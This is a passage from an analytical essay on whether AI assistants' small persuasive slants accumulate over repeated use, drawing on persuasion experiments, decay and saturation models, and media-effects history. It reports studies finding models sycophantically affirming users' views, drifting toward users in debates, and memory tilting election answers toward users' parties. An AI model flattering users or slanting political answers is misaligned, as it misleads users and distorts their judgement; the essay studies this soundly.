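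| People asking | Typical average shift, random errors (points) | Expected average shift, shared lean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The lean would be indistinguishable from chance among 100 people, but among a million it is a hundred times larger than chance would typically produce. A lean too slight to notice in any one conversation can therefore be all that remains once the errors cancel out.

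The evidence that real assistants have such a lean is thin. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. They found that it tended towards a liberal framing, even without the instruction to act as a historian. This is evidence that one model leans the same way across summaries of one kind of topic, and Shu and colleagues say that the bias may vary between models. If competing assistants lean in different directions, their influences would again partly cancel out, but if they lean in the same direction, switching assistants gives no protection.

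The table also shows a limit of the argument, which is that averaging preserves the lean but doesn't increase it. A shift of 0.1 points in a million people is still 0.1 points, which could matter in a very close election but would otherwise be hard to detect. Naaman's remark about Pennsylvania is an argument of this kind, since it depends on how many people a biased model reaches. Karell's remark about compounding is about the same person meeting the same lean repeatedly. Only this repeated exposure could produce a large change in what people think, and a shared lean is necessary for that but not sufficient.

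### The dispute over small effects

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether small effects deserve attention because they repeat. Robert Abelson made an early case that they do in a 1985 paper on what he called a "variance explanation paradox", subtitled "When a little is a lot". Funder and Ozer (2019) quantified this argument in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. They measure effects by the correlation *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other. They consider an *r* of 0.05 very small for explaining a single event but think it could have consequences in the "not-very long run".

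Funder and Ozer recommend a display that makes this easier to see. If half of all cases succeed and half fail, the percentage that succeed with the treatment is 50 plus 50 times *r*. An *r* of 0.05 therefore gives 52.5 successes in a hundred with the treatment and 47.5 without it. That difference hardly matters on one occasion, but over 1,000 occasions it comes to 525 successes against 475. The effect of the default history summaries, 0.14 SD, converts to an *r* of about 0.07, so by this standard it is small in the short run but possibly important over time.

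Friedrich Götz and colleagues went further in 2022 and called small effects the indispensable foundation of a cumulative psychology. According to *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, a reply to them, they claimed that small effects add up in psychology much as they do in genetics and become meaningful at scale and over time. The reply calls the comparison with genetics misleading.

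Anvari, Kievit and colleagues raise the objection that matters most for AI persuasion in *Not all effects are indispensable*. They accept that small effects can build up, but argue that anyone who relies on this must explain how it happens and why nothing stops it. They found that by early 2022, 31 of the 48 works citing Götz and colleagues had done so to justify the importance of an effect, and none had considered an argument against its importance.

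This objection seems right. Funder and Ozer's display counts successes, and such a tally can only rise, whereas an attitude can slip back. If the effect of the default history summaries simply added up, 2.5 points at a time, 40 readings would move someone from one end of a 0 to 100 scale to the other. That is implausible, so something must slow the process down, and the disagreement is over how much and how soon.

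Anvari and colleagues list several things that could keep small effects from adding up. People may get used to a stimulus and stop responding to it (habituation), or push back against an attempt to change them (reactance). They may also return to a set point after each disturbance, as people's happiness often does after their circumstances change. Exposures after the first few may also add little. In an experiment on street crowds, people staring up at an empty sky got passers-by to look up too, but going from five starers to fifteen made little further difference.

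These obstacles don't all apply equally to an assistant. Reactance should be weak when people don't notice the slant, and the failed warnings suggest that it may be weak even when they know about it. People are more likely to habituate to a repeated slogan than to a slant that appears in answers to different questions each day. A set point looks like the most serious obstacle, because a person's family, party and usual news sources continue to influence them in the same directions as before. But Anvari and colleagues also describe cascades, in which an effect on one person spreads to others. In an experiment with 61 million Facebook users, messages encouraging people to vote also affected their close friends. If assistants also slowly changed the views of a person's friends and family, the set point could move.

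Anvari and colleagues place the same burden on people who dismiss an effect. Someone who says that daily exposure to a slanted assistant will have no cumulative effect needs to name the mechanism that will cancel the assistant's influence and give a reason to expect that mechanism to be strong enough.

One experiment did involve many repetitions, though with a very different kind of judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They first did 150 trials on their own, during which a slight initial bias in their answers disappeared. In the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the answer of a biased AI, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and contact with the AI increased their bias. So repeated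 contact with a consistent error can shift people's judgement. But hardly anyone has a stake in how sad a set of faces looks, or has friends or a political party to pull them back to their original judgement.

### What an assistant learns about its user

If long use makes an assistant more persuasive, the most likely reason is that it gets to know the user. In experiments, however, information about the person has made models barely more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model each participant's initial rating and written explanation of it. They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and party. They also trained a second model to pick the reply that looked most persuasive for that individual. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and never more than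 one point.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues got a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on whether teachers' views belong in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 challenged each participant's position with a generic message, a message tailored to their personal details, a six-turn debate, or a gentler interview that invited them to find their own reasons to change. Most of these approaches moved people by 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the scale. The tailored message had no clear advantage over the generic one, though the experiments were large enough to detect an advantage of about two points.

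Defenders of the cumulative-influence reading reply that both teams tested profiles containing little information. A questionnaire filled in minutes earlier reveals much less about someone than an assistant learns from six months of their questions about health, money and marriage. Argyle and colleagues themselves suggest that some hard-to-obtain fact might make a tailored message work better, and that repeated contact might change attitudes more than their brief exchanges did.

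The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the British models already had each person's own explanation of their view on the issue being discussed. It isn't obvious that a year of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets would be more useful for arguing about rent control. If long memory does help, the reason may not be better-aimed arguments. An assistant might learn which kinds of answer a particular user accepts, or users might trust it more because it has been right about other things. Short experiments can't test either possibility, though trials lasting several days come closer. The small effect of personalisation in short experiments is therefore evidence against the power of clever targeting, but much weaker evidence about the effects of a long relationship.

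There is some evidence that ChatGPT's memory changes the answers users read. In the last four days before the 2026 midterms, Princeton CITP recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each election question through each user's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, whom to vote for and local campaign news. Two language models from different companies then rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale, with no indication of which answers had used memory.

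With memory on, answers moved 0.10 SD towards the user's party. This SD measures the spread in the slant of answers, so it can't be compared with the SDs of people's opinions in the other studies. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's side 19% of the time and at least a point further away 14% of the time. The slant was in what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. A simpler measure that needs no AI judge gave partly similar results. Turning memory on cut the share of answers to Democrats that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%, but there was no clear change for Republicans.

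These results are preliminary, and the tilt is small compared with the ordinary variation in ChatGPT's answers. Going by the Princeton figures, two answers to the same question with the same settings typically differ by about 0.6 SD, six times the tilt. As with the coin tosses, though, this variation should average out over many questions, leaving the tilt. The audit measured only the answers, not whether they changed anyone's opinion.

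### Moving people or confirming them

The Princeton result also complicates the argument about a shared lean. If memory tilts answers towards each user's own party, Democrats and Republicans are pushed in opposite directions, and the effects largely cancel out in the population average. Suppose half of a population stands at 40 on some scale and half at 60. If assistants push each half two points further from the middle, to 38 and 62, the average stays at 50 but the gap between the halves grows from 20 points to 24.

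A large cumulative influence could take two forms. Assistants could move people away from their views, as a lean shared across assistants would do to people who disagree with it. They could also reinforce existing views, making people more certain or more extreme. Most persuasion experiments test the first form, because researchers have the AI argue against the participant's position.

Assistants may reinforce users' existing views because language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the agreeable answers more, were more likely to return to the models that gave them, and often called these models "objective" or "fair".

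Even an assistant instructed to disagree can move towards its user's position. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had participants debate a chatbot for at least ten minutes on one of 50 controversial topics, with the chatbot starting on the opposite side. A control group read an opposing statement and could search the web. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot moved a good deal towards their position. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. With 266 people in three groups, the study could easily have missed a shift of a few points in people's opinions. But it suggests that a user who keeps talking to a personalised assistant may encounter less disagreement as the conversation goes on.

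The two forms can offset each other. Suppose that an assistant's answers lean one unit to the left for everyone, and that memory then tilts them one unit towards each user's own side. Users on the left get a push of two units, and users on the right get none. The average push is still one unit, but it all goes to people who already agree. An assistant that flatters everyone therefore can't also push everyone strongly in the same direction. The most dramatic versions of the cumulative-influence reading, in which a single company's model slowly converts a country, require the shared lean to be stronger than the tilt towards each user's side.

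The experiments don't show which form is more likely. Shu and colleagues found that conservative framing had a clear effect only on readers who were already conservative, which looks like reinforcement, while liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts. In the British study, people who began as opponents moved furthest, perhaps because they had the most room to move. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points.

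Reinforcement is also harder to attribute to AI. People with firm opinions already choose friends and news that agree with them, and an assistant that also agrees may only replace some of that agreement. If it replaces a partisan website, its user could end up less extreme than they would have been without it.

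## How repeated small shifts build up, fade or level off

A simple model can quantify the conditions under which small shifts build up. It helps identify which facts the dispute depends on, although it can't establish those facts.

### When everything fades at one rate

Suppose an assistant pushes a user's opinion *b* points in the same direction every day, and that a share *r* of any shift survives from one day to the next. Today's total is what remains of yesterday's total plus the new push:

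total today = *r* × total yesterday + *b*

The total is *b* on the first day, *b* + *rb* on the second, and *b* + *rb* + *r*²*b* on the third. After *n* days it is *b*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). Because *r* is less than 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the total settles at *b*/(1 − *r*). It levels off because a larger total loses more each day, until the daily loss nearly equals the daily gain.

This model comes from advertising. In 1962 Nerlove and Arrow proposed that past advertising leaves a firm with a stock of goodwill that depreciates over time. Grabowski (1977), in *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand*, expressed the stock as this period's advertising plus what remains of last period's stock. Simon Broadbent called it "adstock" in 1979. Marketing analysts still use the same formula, as in *When Predictive Fit Misleads* (2026), which compares ways of estimating what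 advertising earns.

In the British experiment, about 40% of the effect of a conversation was left after a month. If shifts fade at a constant rate, then *r*³⁰ = 0.4, which makes *r* about 0.97, so about 3% of the remaining shift fades each day. No study provides a value for *b*. As an illustration, if *b* were 0.1 points a day, roughly a hundredth of the effect of one of the British conversations, the total would be about 2.7 points after eight weeks. It would level off near 3.3 points, even if the same slant continued for another ten years.

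This result favours the minimal-effects reading, since the total never exceeds about 33 days' worth of pushes. But those 3.3 points remain for as long as the slant does. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) similarly argues that the short-term effects of political communication in general become long-term ones when the messages that cause them never stop.

An ordinary experiment also has little chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points. If answers have an SD of 25 points, a simple comparison would need about a million people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. Adjusting for people's starting opinions would reduce that number, but probably not enough to make the study practical. A study that finds no effect from one slanted answer therefore can't rule out the 3.3-point shift.

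### When part of each shift lasts

One follow-up survey can't show whether a shift in opinion keeps fading or levels off. Suppose that 30% of each shift never fades and the other 70% fades at about 6% a day. After 30 days, about 40% of the shift remains, as before.

With the same illustrative push of 0.1 points a day, the fading part levels off at about 1.1 points, but the permanent part grows by 0.03 points every day. The total after eight weeks is about 2.8 points, compared with 2.7 when everything fades at one rate. After a year it is about 12 points, compared with 3.3. A one-month follow-up can't distinguish the two models. An eight-week trial of daily use can't either, because the totals would differ by less than a tenth of a point, which is too small for any realistic trial to detect.

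Hill and colleagues describe two ways people form opinions, which suggest that some effects of a message fade and others last. Often people base an opinion on whatever they can remember at the moment, so a message affects them only while they remember it. Sometimes they weigh a message as it arrives and update a running judgement, which can survive after they forget the message. Since most people pay little attention to political messages, Hill and colleagues expected a lot of short-lived change and a little that lasts.

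They found roughly this pattern for advertising in the 2000 US presidential election. The effects had a half-life of about four days, but a small part lasted at least six weeks. In races for lower offices in 2006, the half-life was one or two days, and they detected no lasting effect. The permanent share can therefore differ between settings, so an estimate from one may not apply to another. *Adstock Modelling for the Long Term*, a later paper by Broadbent and Fry, describes the usual adstock model, with its short half-life, as a way of representing effects that last a few weeks.

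Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,782 participants from the contests between AI and human persuaders rate their attitudes again after five to ten months, with a median of ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

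After ten months, about a thousandth of a point would remain if 3% of the effect faded every day, and 3.9 points would remain if 30% of it never faded. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, so neither assumption fits well. This test is rough because the 40% figure comes from an earlier study with a different mix of AI models and issues. Still, it is evidence that some of the effect lasts much longer than we would expect from the one-month figure alone, and that the permanent share is below 30%.

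What remains after ten months could still be fading slowly. If a quarter of each push has a half-life of one year and the rest fades within weeks, retention is also about 40% at one month and 14% at ten months. The table shows the totals from a daily push of 0.1 points under each assumption, if the pushes add up. The totals are illustrative, and every row has 40% retention after 30 days.

| What happens to each push | Total after 8 weeks (points) | After 1 year | After 5 years |
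|---|---|---|---|
| All of it fades at one rate | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 30% never fades | 2.8 | 12 | 56 |
| 14% never fades | 2.7 | 7.3 | 28 |
| A quarter fades with a one-year half-life | 2.8 | 8.1 | 14 |

The two rows that fit the newer follow-up give a total of 7 to 8 points after a year, more than double the total when the whole effect fades at one rate. The confidence interval for the share of the effect that remains runs from 3% to 26%. If that remainder is permanent, the total after a year is between about 4 and 11 points.

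The immediate measurement is also uncertain. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* gives two reasons why an effect might shrink between surveys. People may forget what they learned, or a demand effect may have inflated the first measurement and then disappeared.

Correcting for a demand effect can raise the long-run total, even though it makes each push smaller. Suppose that a third of a measured 0.1-point push is a demand effect that has gone by the follow-up. The real push is then 0.067 points, and the 0.04 points left after a month are 60% of it. If everything fades at one rate, the total settles at 3.9 points instead of 3.3. The corrected total is lower in the early weeks, but it ends up higher because the real part of the shift fades more slowly than the uncorrected figures suggest.

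Retention can appear to exceed 100%. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared a chatbot that argued about moral judgements with a neutral one, and found a slightly larger effect after two weeks than straight afterwards. The study had only about 50 participants, so the apparent growth could easily be chance. But if shifts do sometimes grow after a conversation ends, a single daily retention rate is the wrong way to describe them.

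### Why the pushes must get smaller

The calculations so far assume that every push is the same size, whatever came before it, which can't be right for large pushes. If one conversation a week shifts someone by 10 points and the shift fades by 3% a day, about 81% of it survives from one week to the next, so the total settles near 10/0.19, or 52 points. Someone who began at 50 on a 100-point scale would end up above 100. With a conversation every day, the total shift would settle above 330 points.

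No one expects a weekly chat about rent control to keep shifting a person's views by the same amount forever, so saturation must set in and make later conversations less effective. Advertising researchers have included saturation in their models since at least 1957, when *An Operations-Research Study of Sales Response to Advertising* (Vidale and Wolfe) used three quantities: how strongly sales respond to advertising, how fast they decay without it, and the level at which they saturate. *Advertising Models* (2021) writes the equation with the boost from advertising multiplied by (*M* − *S*)/*M*, where *S* is current sales and *M* is the saturation level. The boost is at full strength when sales are zero, at half strength when they are halfway to the saturation level, and zero when they reach it.

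The same rule can apply to an attitude. If a set of arguments can move a person by at most 20 points, someone who has already moved 10 shifts only half as much as usual the next time. Under that limit, the total shift from the weekly conversations settles near 17 points instead of 52. If the only limit is the top of the scale, 50 points away, it settles near 28.

A limit of 20 points makes less difference to the daily push of 0.1. If everything fades at one rate, the total levels off at about 2.9 points instead of 3.3. If 30% never fades, the total after a year is 8.8 points instead of 12, and it keeps rising towards 20. So if part of every push is permanent and nothing pulls the person back, they end up near the limit, and the size of the permanent share affects only how fast they approach it.

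These limits are invented, and the shape of saturation is hard to establish even in marketing, which has years of sales data. *When Predictive Fit Misleads* compares four economically plausible curves. In two, returns diminish from the start. The other two are S-shaped, so a little advertising does almost nothing, then returns rise, and saturation sets in later. The choice of curve matters most when spending is low. Extrapolating from a study of one exposure would understate what ten could do if attitudes followed an S-shaped curve, and overstate it if returns diminished from the start.

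The best hint about whether AI persuasion levels off comes from single conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human-length messages, it made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. It moved people by nearly 10 points with 12 claims and by about 14 with 37, so the extra 25 claims went with only about 4 more points. The limit also changed other things, including how much people enjoyed the conversation, so the claims may not explain the whole difference. But across the human and AI groups in two of the studies, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount.

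If AI persuades mainly by giving people new information, the effect of repeating the same case each week should level off quickly, because the user will have heard the best arguments by the fifth conversation. The effect of slanted answers to different questions should take longer to level off, since an answer about strikes and one about taxes can lean the same way while using different facts. No experiment described so far has compared the two.

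New information can also replace the old instead of adding to it. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Mitchell (2012) in which participants learned one new position of a fictitious candidate each week and then rated the candidate. Each rating depended mostly on the latest position. Participants kept a running judgement of the earlier positions but hardly used it. If people judge a policy by the last answer they read about it, a year of slanted answers may have little more effect than the most recent few.

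Measuring saturation across separate exposures is difficult. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had Americans read partisan articles about marijuana in two surveys a week apart and tried to compare two exposures with one. For Fox News, the confidence interval for the effect of two articles ran from about −5 to 5.7 times the effect of one, so the second article could have doubled the effect, added nothing or reversed it. Baum and colleagues calculated that even a simplified version of the experiment would need over 12,000 participants, assuming the second article works as well as the first.

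### Opposing pushes

If a person uses one assistant that pushes them 0.1 points to the left each day and another that pushes them 0.06 points to the right, the net push is 0.04 points to the left, and every total in the table falls by 60%. If the two pushes are equal, no shift builds up.

Rival messages from newspapers and friends can keep public opinion stable without weakening the AI's influence, because many of them would arrive with or without the AI. Suppose a slanted assistant pushes someone left and a newspaper pushes them right by the same amount. Their opinion stays where it is, but without the assistant it would have moved right. A survey that follows only this person would show no change, even though the assistant had its full effect.

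The assistant's effect shrinks when it provokes opposition, as when friends start to argue with someone whose views have drifted. If this opposition starts once the shift is large enough to notice and removes 1% of the total each day, including the 30% of each push that would otherwise be permanent, the total levels off near 4 points instead of climbing without limit. A one-month follow-up already reflects any pushback during that month, so subtracting it again would count it twice. But a single conversation may produce too small a change for anyone around the person to notice, in which case the follow-up is little evidence of how friends would respond to a larger one.

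### The quantities that decide between the readings

A tiny push, early saturation, rare exposure or strong opposition could each keep the total small. Large pushes could still add up even if none of their effect were permanent. At 0.5 points a day, the total would reach about 17 points if all of the effect faded at one rate and there were no saturation. The cumulative-influence reading therefore doesn't strictly depend on permanent change, but it does depend on each of the other quantities being favourable. The examples in the table are again illustrations, based on a daily push of 0.1 points.

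| Quantity | How it changes the illustrative total | What a single-exposure experiment can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Push per exposure | Doubling it doubles the total, as long as saturation is far off | The effect of an open argument, but hardly that of a very slight slant |
| Permanent share | Raising it from zero to 30% raises the one-year total from 3.3 points to 12 | An upper limit, if a follow-up comes many months later |
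| Saturation | With 30% permanent, a 20-point limit lowers the one-year total from 12 points to 8.8 | Nothing about later exposures |
| Frequency | A push every other day instead of every day halves the total | Nothing, because the researchers decide it |
| Opposition | With 30% permanent, resistance that removes 1% of the total a day holds it near 4 points | Only the response to a single shift |

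## What research on newspapers, television and social media found

For decades before chatbots, media researchers disputed whether small effects build up. Some of the sources they studied, such as a cable news channel, reached the same people for years, so the results give rough values for some of the quantities in the model above. However, these sources differ from an AI assistant in important ways.

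### The Erie County panel

Few researchers probably ever believed that propaganda was all-powerful, although the usual history of the field begins with that belief, which research then refuted. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call it the "magic bullet" theory, in which a message reaches everyone in the audience and affects them all in the same way. Mutz (2012) notes in *The Great Divide* that historians would struggle to find a scholar between the world wars who claimed to have evidence of massive effects. Scholars of the time feared propaganda and taught the public to recognise it, but they mostly assumed its power.

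*The People's Choice* (1944), by Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, did most to establish the opposite view. The study followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. The researchers selected four groups of about 600 people, according to the archived record of their data, *Erie County Study, 1940* (1984). They interviewed one group every month from May to November and each of the others only once more, to check whether the monthly interviews were changing people. The groups differed little.

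About half the voters had already chosen a candidate in May, before the parties had nominated anyone. The campaign mainly gave these people reasons to keep their choice, which the researchers called reinforcement. Another 14% or so were undecided and later chose the candidate whom people of their background usually supported. The researchers could predict people's votes fairly well from their wealth, their religion and whether they lived in a rural area. Of those whose background pointed most strongly to the Republicans, 74% voted Republican, compared with 17% of those whose background pointed most strongly to the Democrats. Only about 8% of voters switched from one party to the other.

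Many voters also paid little attention. In the last 12 days of the campaign, 54% heard at least one political talk on the radio and 51% read at least one front-page campaign story. The two groups were largely the same people, and most of them had made up their minds long before. When interviewers asked people where they had come across political arguments, they mentioned friends and relatives more often than radio or newspapers. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to well-informed "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else.

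In 1960 Joseph Klapper summarized this and later work in *The Effects of Mass Communication*. He concluded that the media usually reinforce the views people already hold and seldom change them. His book persuaded much of the field, and a few years later Krugman wrote in *The Impact of Television Advertising* that nobody had done more than Klapper to convince researchers that the media's powers are limited.

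The Erie County evidence didn't fully support the conclusion. As with the 2026 midterms, there was no comparison group that had gone without the campaign. Reinforcement may also be a large effect, if some of those steady voters would have drifted away without a supply of arguments. And the study began in May, when half the county had already decided, so six months of interviews couldn't measure how years of newspapers had shaped those decisions.

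### Television as a slow influence

In the 1970s, George Gerbner, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that television influences people slowly, through a picture of the world repeated across thousands of programmes rather than through any single programme. His "cultivation theory" holds that people who watch television for years come to believe this picture.

Gerbner's team first recorded what television showed, including how often its characters encountered violence. The researchers then asked viewers questions with a "television answer" and a more realistic one, such as whether a person's chance of being involved in violence in a given week was closer to one in ten or one in a hundred. Heavy viewers picked the television answer more often than light viewers did. These are beliefs about how the world is, and they affect attitudes only indirectly.

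Chan and Liang (2023) report that a 2021 meta-analysis by Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan of 372 cultivation studies published between 1975 and 2019 found an average correlation of 0.11. In the display that Funder and Ozer recommend, this means that about 55 in 100 heavy viewers give the answer that matches television's portrayal of the world, compared with 45 in 100 light viewers. The correlation stayed much the same over four decades, even though television changed enormously. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2023), in *Cultivation and social media*, found a similar correlation of 0.12 for social media use across 66 samples.

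If the correlation were causal, it would roughly measure the total effect of years of daily exposure. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 SD between the heavier and lighter halves of the audience, or 5 to 6 points on a scale with an SD of 25. That looks more like an effect that levelled off early than one that keeps growing.

Gerbner replied that comparing heavy and light viewers misses whatever has happened to both, because nearly everyone watches television and those who watch little talk to those who watch a lot. He added that small changes can matter, since a fall of a few degrees in average temperature can bring on an ice age. His point about the comparison is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to test, because no survey comparing viewers could detect a change that everyone had undergone equally.

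A more serious problem is that people choose how much to watch. In 1979 Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto and found that heavy viewers were more afraid of crime, as Gerbner would expect. But people in high-crime neighbourhoods watched more television and also had more reason to be afraid. Once the researchers took local crime into account, the overall link between viewing and fear disappeared.

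Findings about politics have the same problem. Chan and Liang describe a study by Morgan and Shanahan (2017) in which television viewing had no direct relationship with support for Donald Trump, but heavy viewers were more likely to hold authoritarian values, and people with those values were more likely to support him. Television may encourage such values, or people who already hold them may watch more of it. Combining hundreds of surveys gives a more precise correlation but doesn't show which way the influence runs, so the correlation of 0.11 is weak evidence that years of television changed anyone.

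### Effects hidden by noise

In *Messages Received*, Larry Bartels (1993) called the state of media research "one of the most notable embarrassments of modern social science". He thought researchers were missing real effects because they measured media exposure badly. People's reports of how often they watch the news contain a good deal of random error, so surveys count some people who hardly watch as viewers and some who do watch as non-viewers. This makes the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

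Bartels used an existing survey of 758 Americans, who were interviewed in early 1980, in June and in September, during the contest between Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. Interviewing each person three times made it possible to separate random error from lasting change. He estimated that random error accounted for about a quarter of the variation in reported news viewing and around 40% of the variation in most of the political opinions.

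He then estimated how news viewing affected 37 opinions, each on a 0-to-100 scale, controlling for people's earlier opinions, party, age, education and race. After the correction for error, regular viewers of network news differed from people who rarely watched by 3 points on average in their overall ratings of the candidates, and by about 6 points in their views of the candidates' competence and Carter's performance. Newspaper effects were about half as large. Without the correction, some effects shrank by as much as half.

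These effects are sizeable for the amount of television involved. A faithful viewer of CBS's evening news saw about 15½ hours of campaign coverage from January to October, 10 of them about who was ahead. But Bartels didn't control who watched. More than half of his individual estimates were also smaller than their standard errors, so the average pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure.

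The correction also made people's opinions look much more stable. Bartels treats an opinion as a weighted average of a person's earlier belief and the new information they take in. Without the correction, more than 80% of the information behind people's views in September seemed to have arrived since February; with it, a little over a third did. So if the news conveyed a view 10 points away from a viewer's own, the viewer would move about 3.3 points toward it.

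If people combine old and new information this way, a source whose message stays the same pulls them towards its own position, and each message closes only part of the remaining gap. A slanted assistant 10 points to the left of a user can't shift that user by more than 10 points, however many years they talk. On this model, a mild slant could move many people slightly but never turn someone into a radical.

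Bartels's results bear on both readings. Stable opinions make any new message less effective, which fits the minimal-effects reading. But Bartels thought it natural to suppose that the opinions people already held in February also depended heavily on the media. He had no data on how those opinions had formed, and said that finding out would take studies much longer than eight months, so his supposition isn't evidence for the cumulative-influence reading.

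### Effects hidden by opposition

In his 1996 chapter *The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived*, Zaller argued that large effects might also not show because opposing messages cancel out. In a general election, someone who follows the news closely hears from both parties and can end up looking just like someone who heard nothing, even if either campaign alone would have moved them a long way.

Iyengar and Simon (2000) make the same point in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*. They expect visible persuasion only when one candidate has a significant advantage. Messages can also cancel over time, and Bartels's figures contain a possible example. Watching network news lowered people's view of Carter's competence by 4.8 points between February and June, then raised it by 4.2 points between June and September. Neither figure is precise enough to be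 sure of, but the example shows how an eight-month study that compared only the start and the end could miss two opposite effects, because the net change would be less than a point.

Who changes their mind also depends on how intense each side's messaging is. Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, argues that the least politically aware people accept almost everything they hear but hear very little, so they are most open to influence in a presidential election, when messages are hard to avoid. In quieter contests, messages reach moderately aware people first, and they are the ones who change. An average over everyone can miss the changes in both groups.

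The danger of Zaller's argument is that it can explain away any failure to find an effect as two opposing effects that cancelled out. But experiments can test the argument. If he is right, randomly giving some people extra messages from one side should have an effect that is easy to detect, because everyone in the experiment is still exposed to the same opposing campaign.

### Audiences that choose their own news

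Some researchers expected media effects to get weaker. Bennett and Iyengar (2008), in *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, argue that broadcast television was influential because it reached people who weren't looking for politics. The three American evening newscasts once had a combined audience of more than 70 million. Perhaps half of these viewers, by their rough estimate, were waiting for the comedy that came on next. Then cable and the internet gave people alternatives, and the newscasts lost more than 30 million viewers between 1968 and 2003.

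Those who still followed the news could now pick a version they agreed with. Iyengar had tested this in 2007 by showing people the same headlines labelled as coming from Fox News, CNN, the BBC or National Public Radio. Republicans preferred the headlines labelled Fox, and Democrats avoided them, even when the stories were about holidays or sport. Bennett and Iyengar concluded that a slanted source would mostly reach people who already shared its slant, so it could reinforce their views but seldom change them.

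Holbert, Garrett and Gleason (2010) replied that reinforcement is also a form of persuasion. They argued that people who prefer news they agree with do not necessarily avoid opposing views, and that entertainment exposes viewers to political messages they did not choose. Bennett and Iyengar, in *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication*, answered that claims about reinforcement also need causal evidence, since partisans may choose partisan news because they already hold strong opinions. They thought the political content of entertainment was too scattered to matter, because theories of persuasion generally assume a clear, repeated message.

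Bennett and Iyengar seem to be right about the limits of survey evidence. A survey can show that Fox viewers are conservative but not that Fox made them so. But their prediction also assumes that people who choose one source would resist a different one, and researchers have since tested that assumption.

### Campaign messages in the field

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In these experiments, campaigns randomly chose which voters would get a visit, call, letter or advertisement. The paper's best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Contact made months before an election changed minds when researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Campaigns were also more persuasive when a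 candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign could identify voters who would be put off by it.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real advertisements on about 34,000 people in 59 survey experiments during the 2016 presidential race. An advertisement shifted ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on voting intentions was about 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were similar among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages.

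These results are difficult for Zaller's argument. The researchers didn't let a rival answer the advertisement during the experiment, and they found no sign that it moved different groups strongly in opposite directions. But they measured the effect of one more message on people who had already heard hundreds. That effect could be close to zero even if the whole campaign had moved those people a good deal. The experiments show that extra messages add little late in a crowded contest, which is also what we would expect if people were already saturated.

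*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes a Texas study that came closer to testing repetition. In January 2006, Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let the researchers randomly assign when its television advertising would begin, and how much there would be, in most parts of the state. The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio while the researchers interviewed roughly 1,000 registered voters a day.

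At the highest volume, the average viewer could have seen the advertisement about ten times in a week. Support for Perry rose by around five percentage points in the week it ran, but almost none of that increase remained a week later. The effect was much larger than that of a single advertisement in an experiment, and it occurred when few rival messages were on the air, which fits Zaller's prediction. However, it faded so fast that only continuous advertising could have sustained it. This fading needs an explanation if small shifts are expected to build up. The most likely one is that a 30-second advertisement reminds people of a candidate but tells them little that they will remember.

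### A channel that stays on the air

Fox News had a consistent slant and people could watch it for years, unlike anything in the campaign experiments. It launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 about 20% of American towns had it on cable. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns. Among otherwise similar towns, whether a town had Fox seemed to depend largely on accidents of cable contracts. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox than in similar towns without it.

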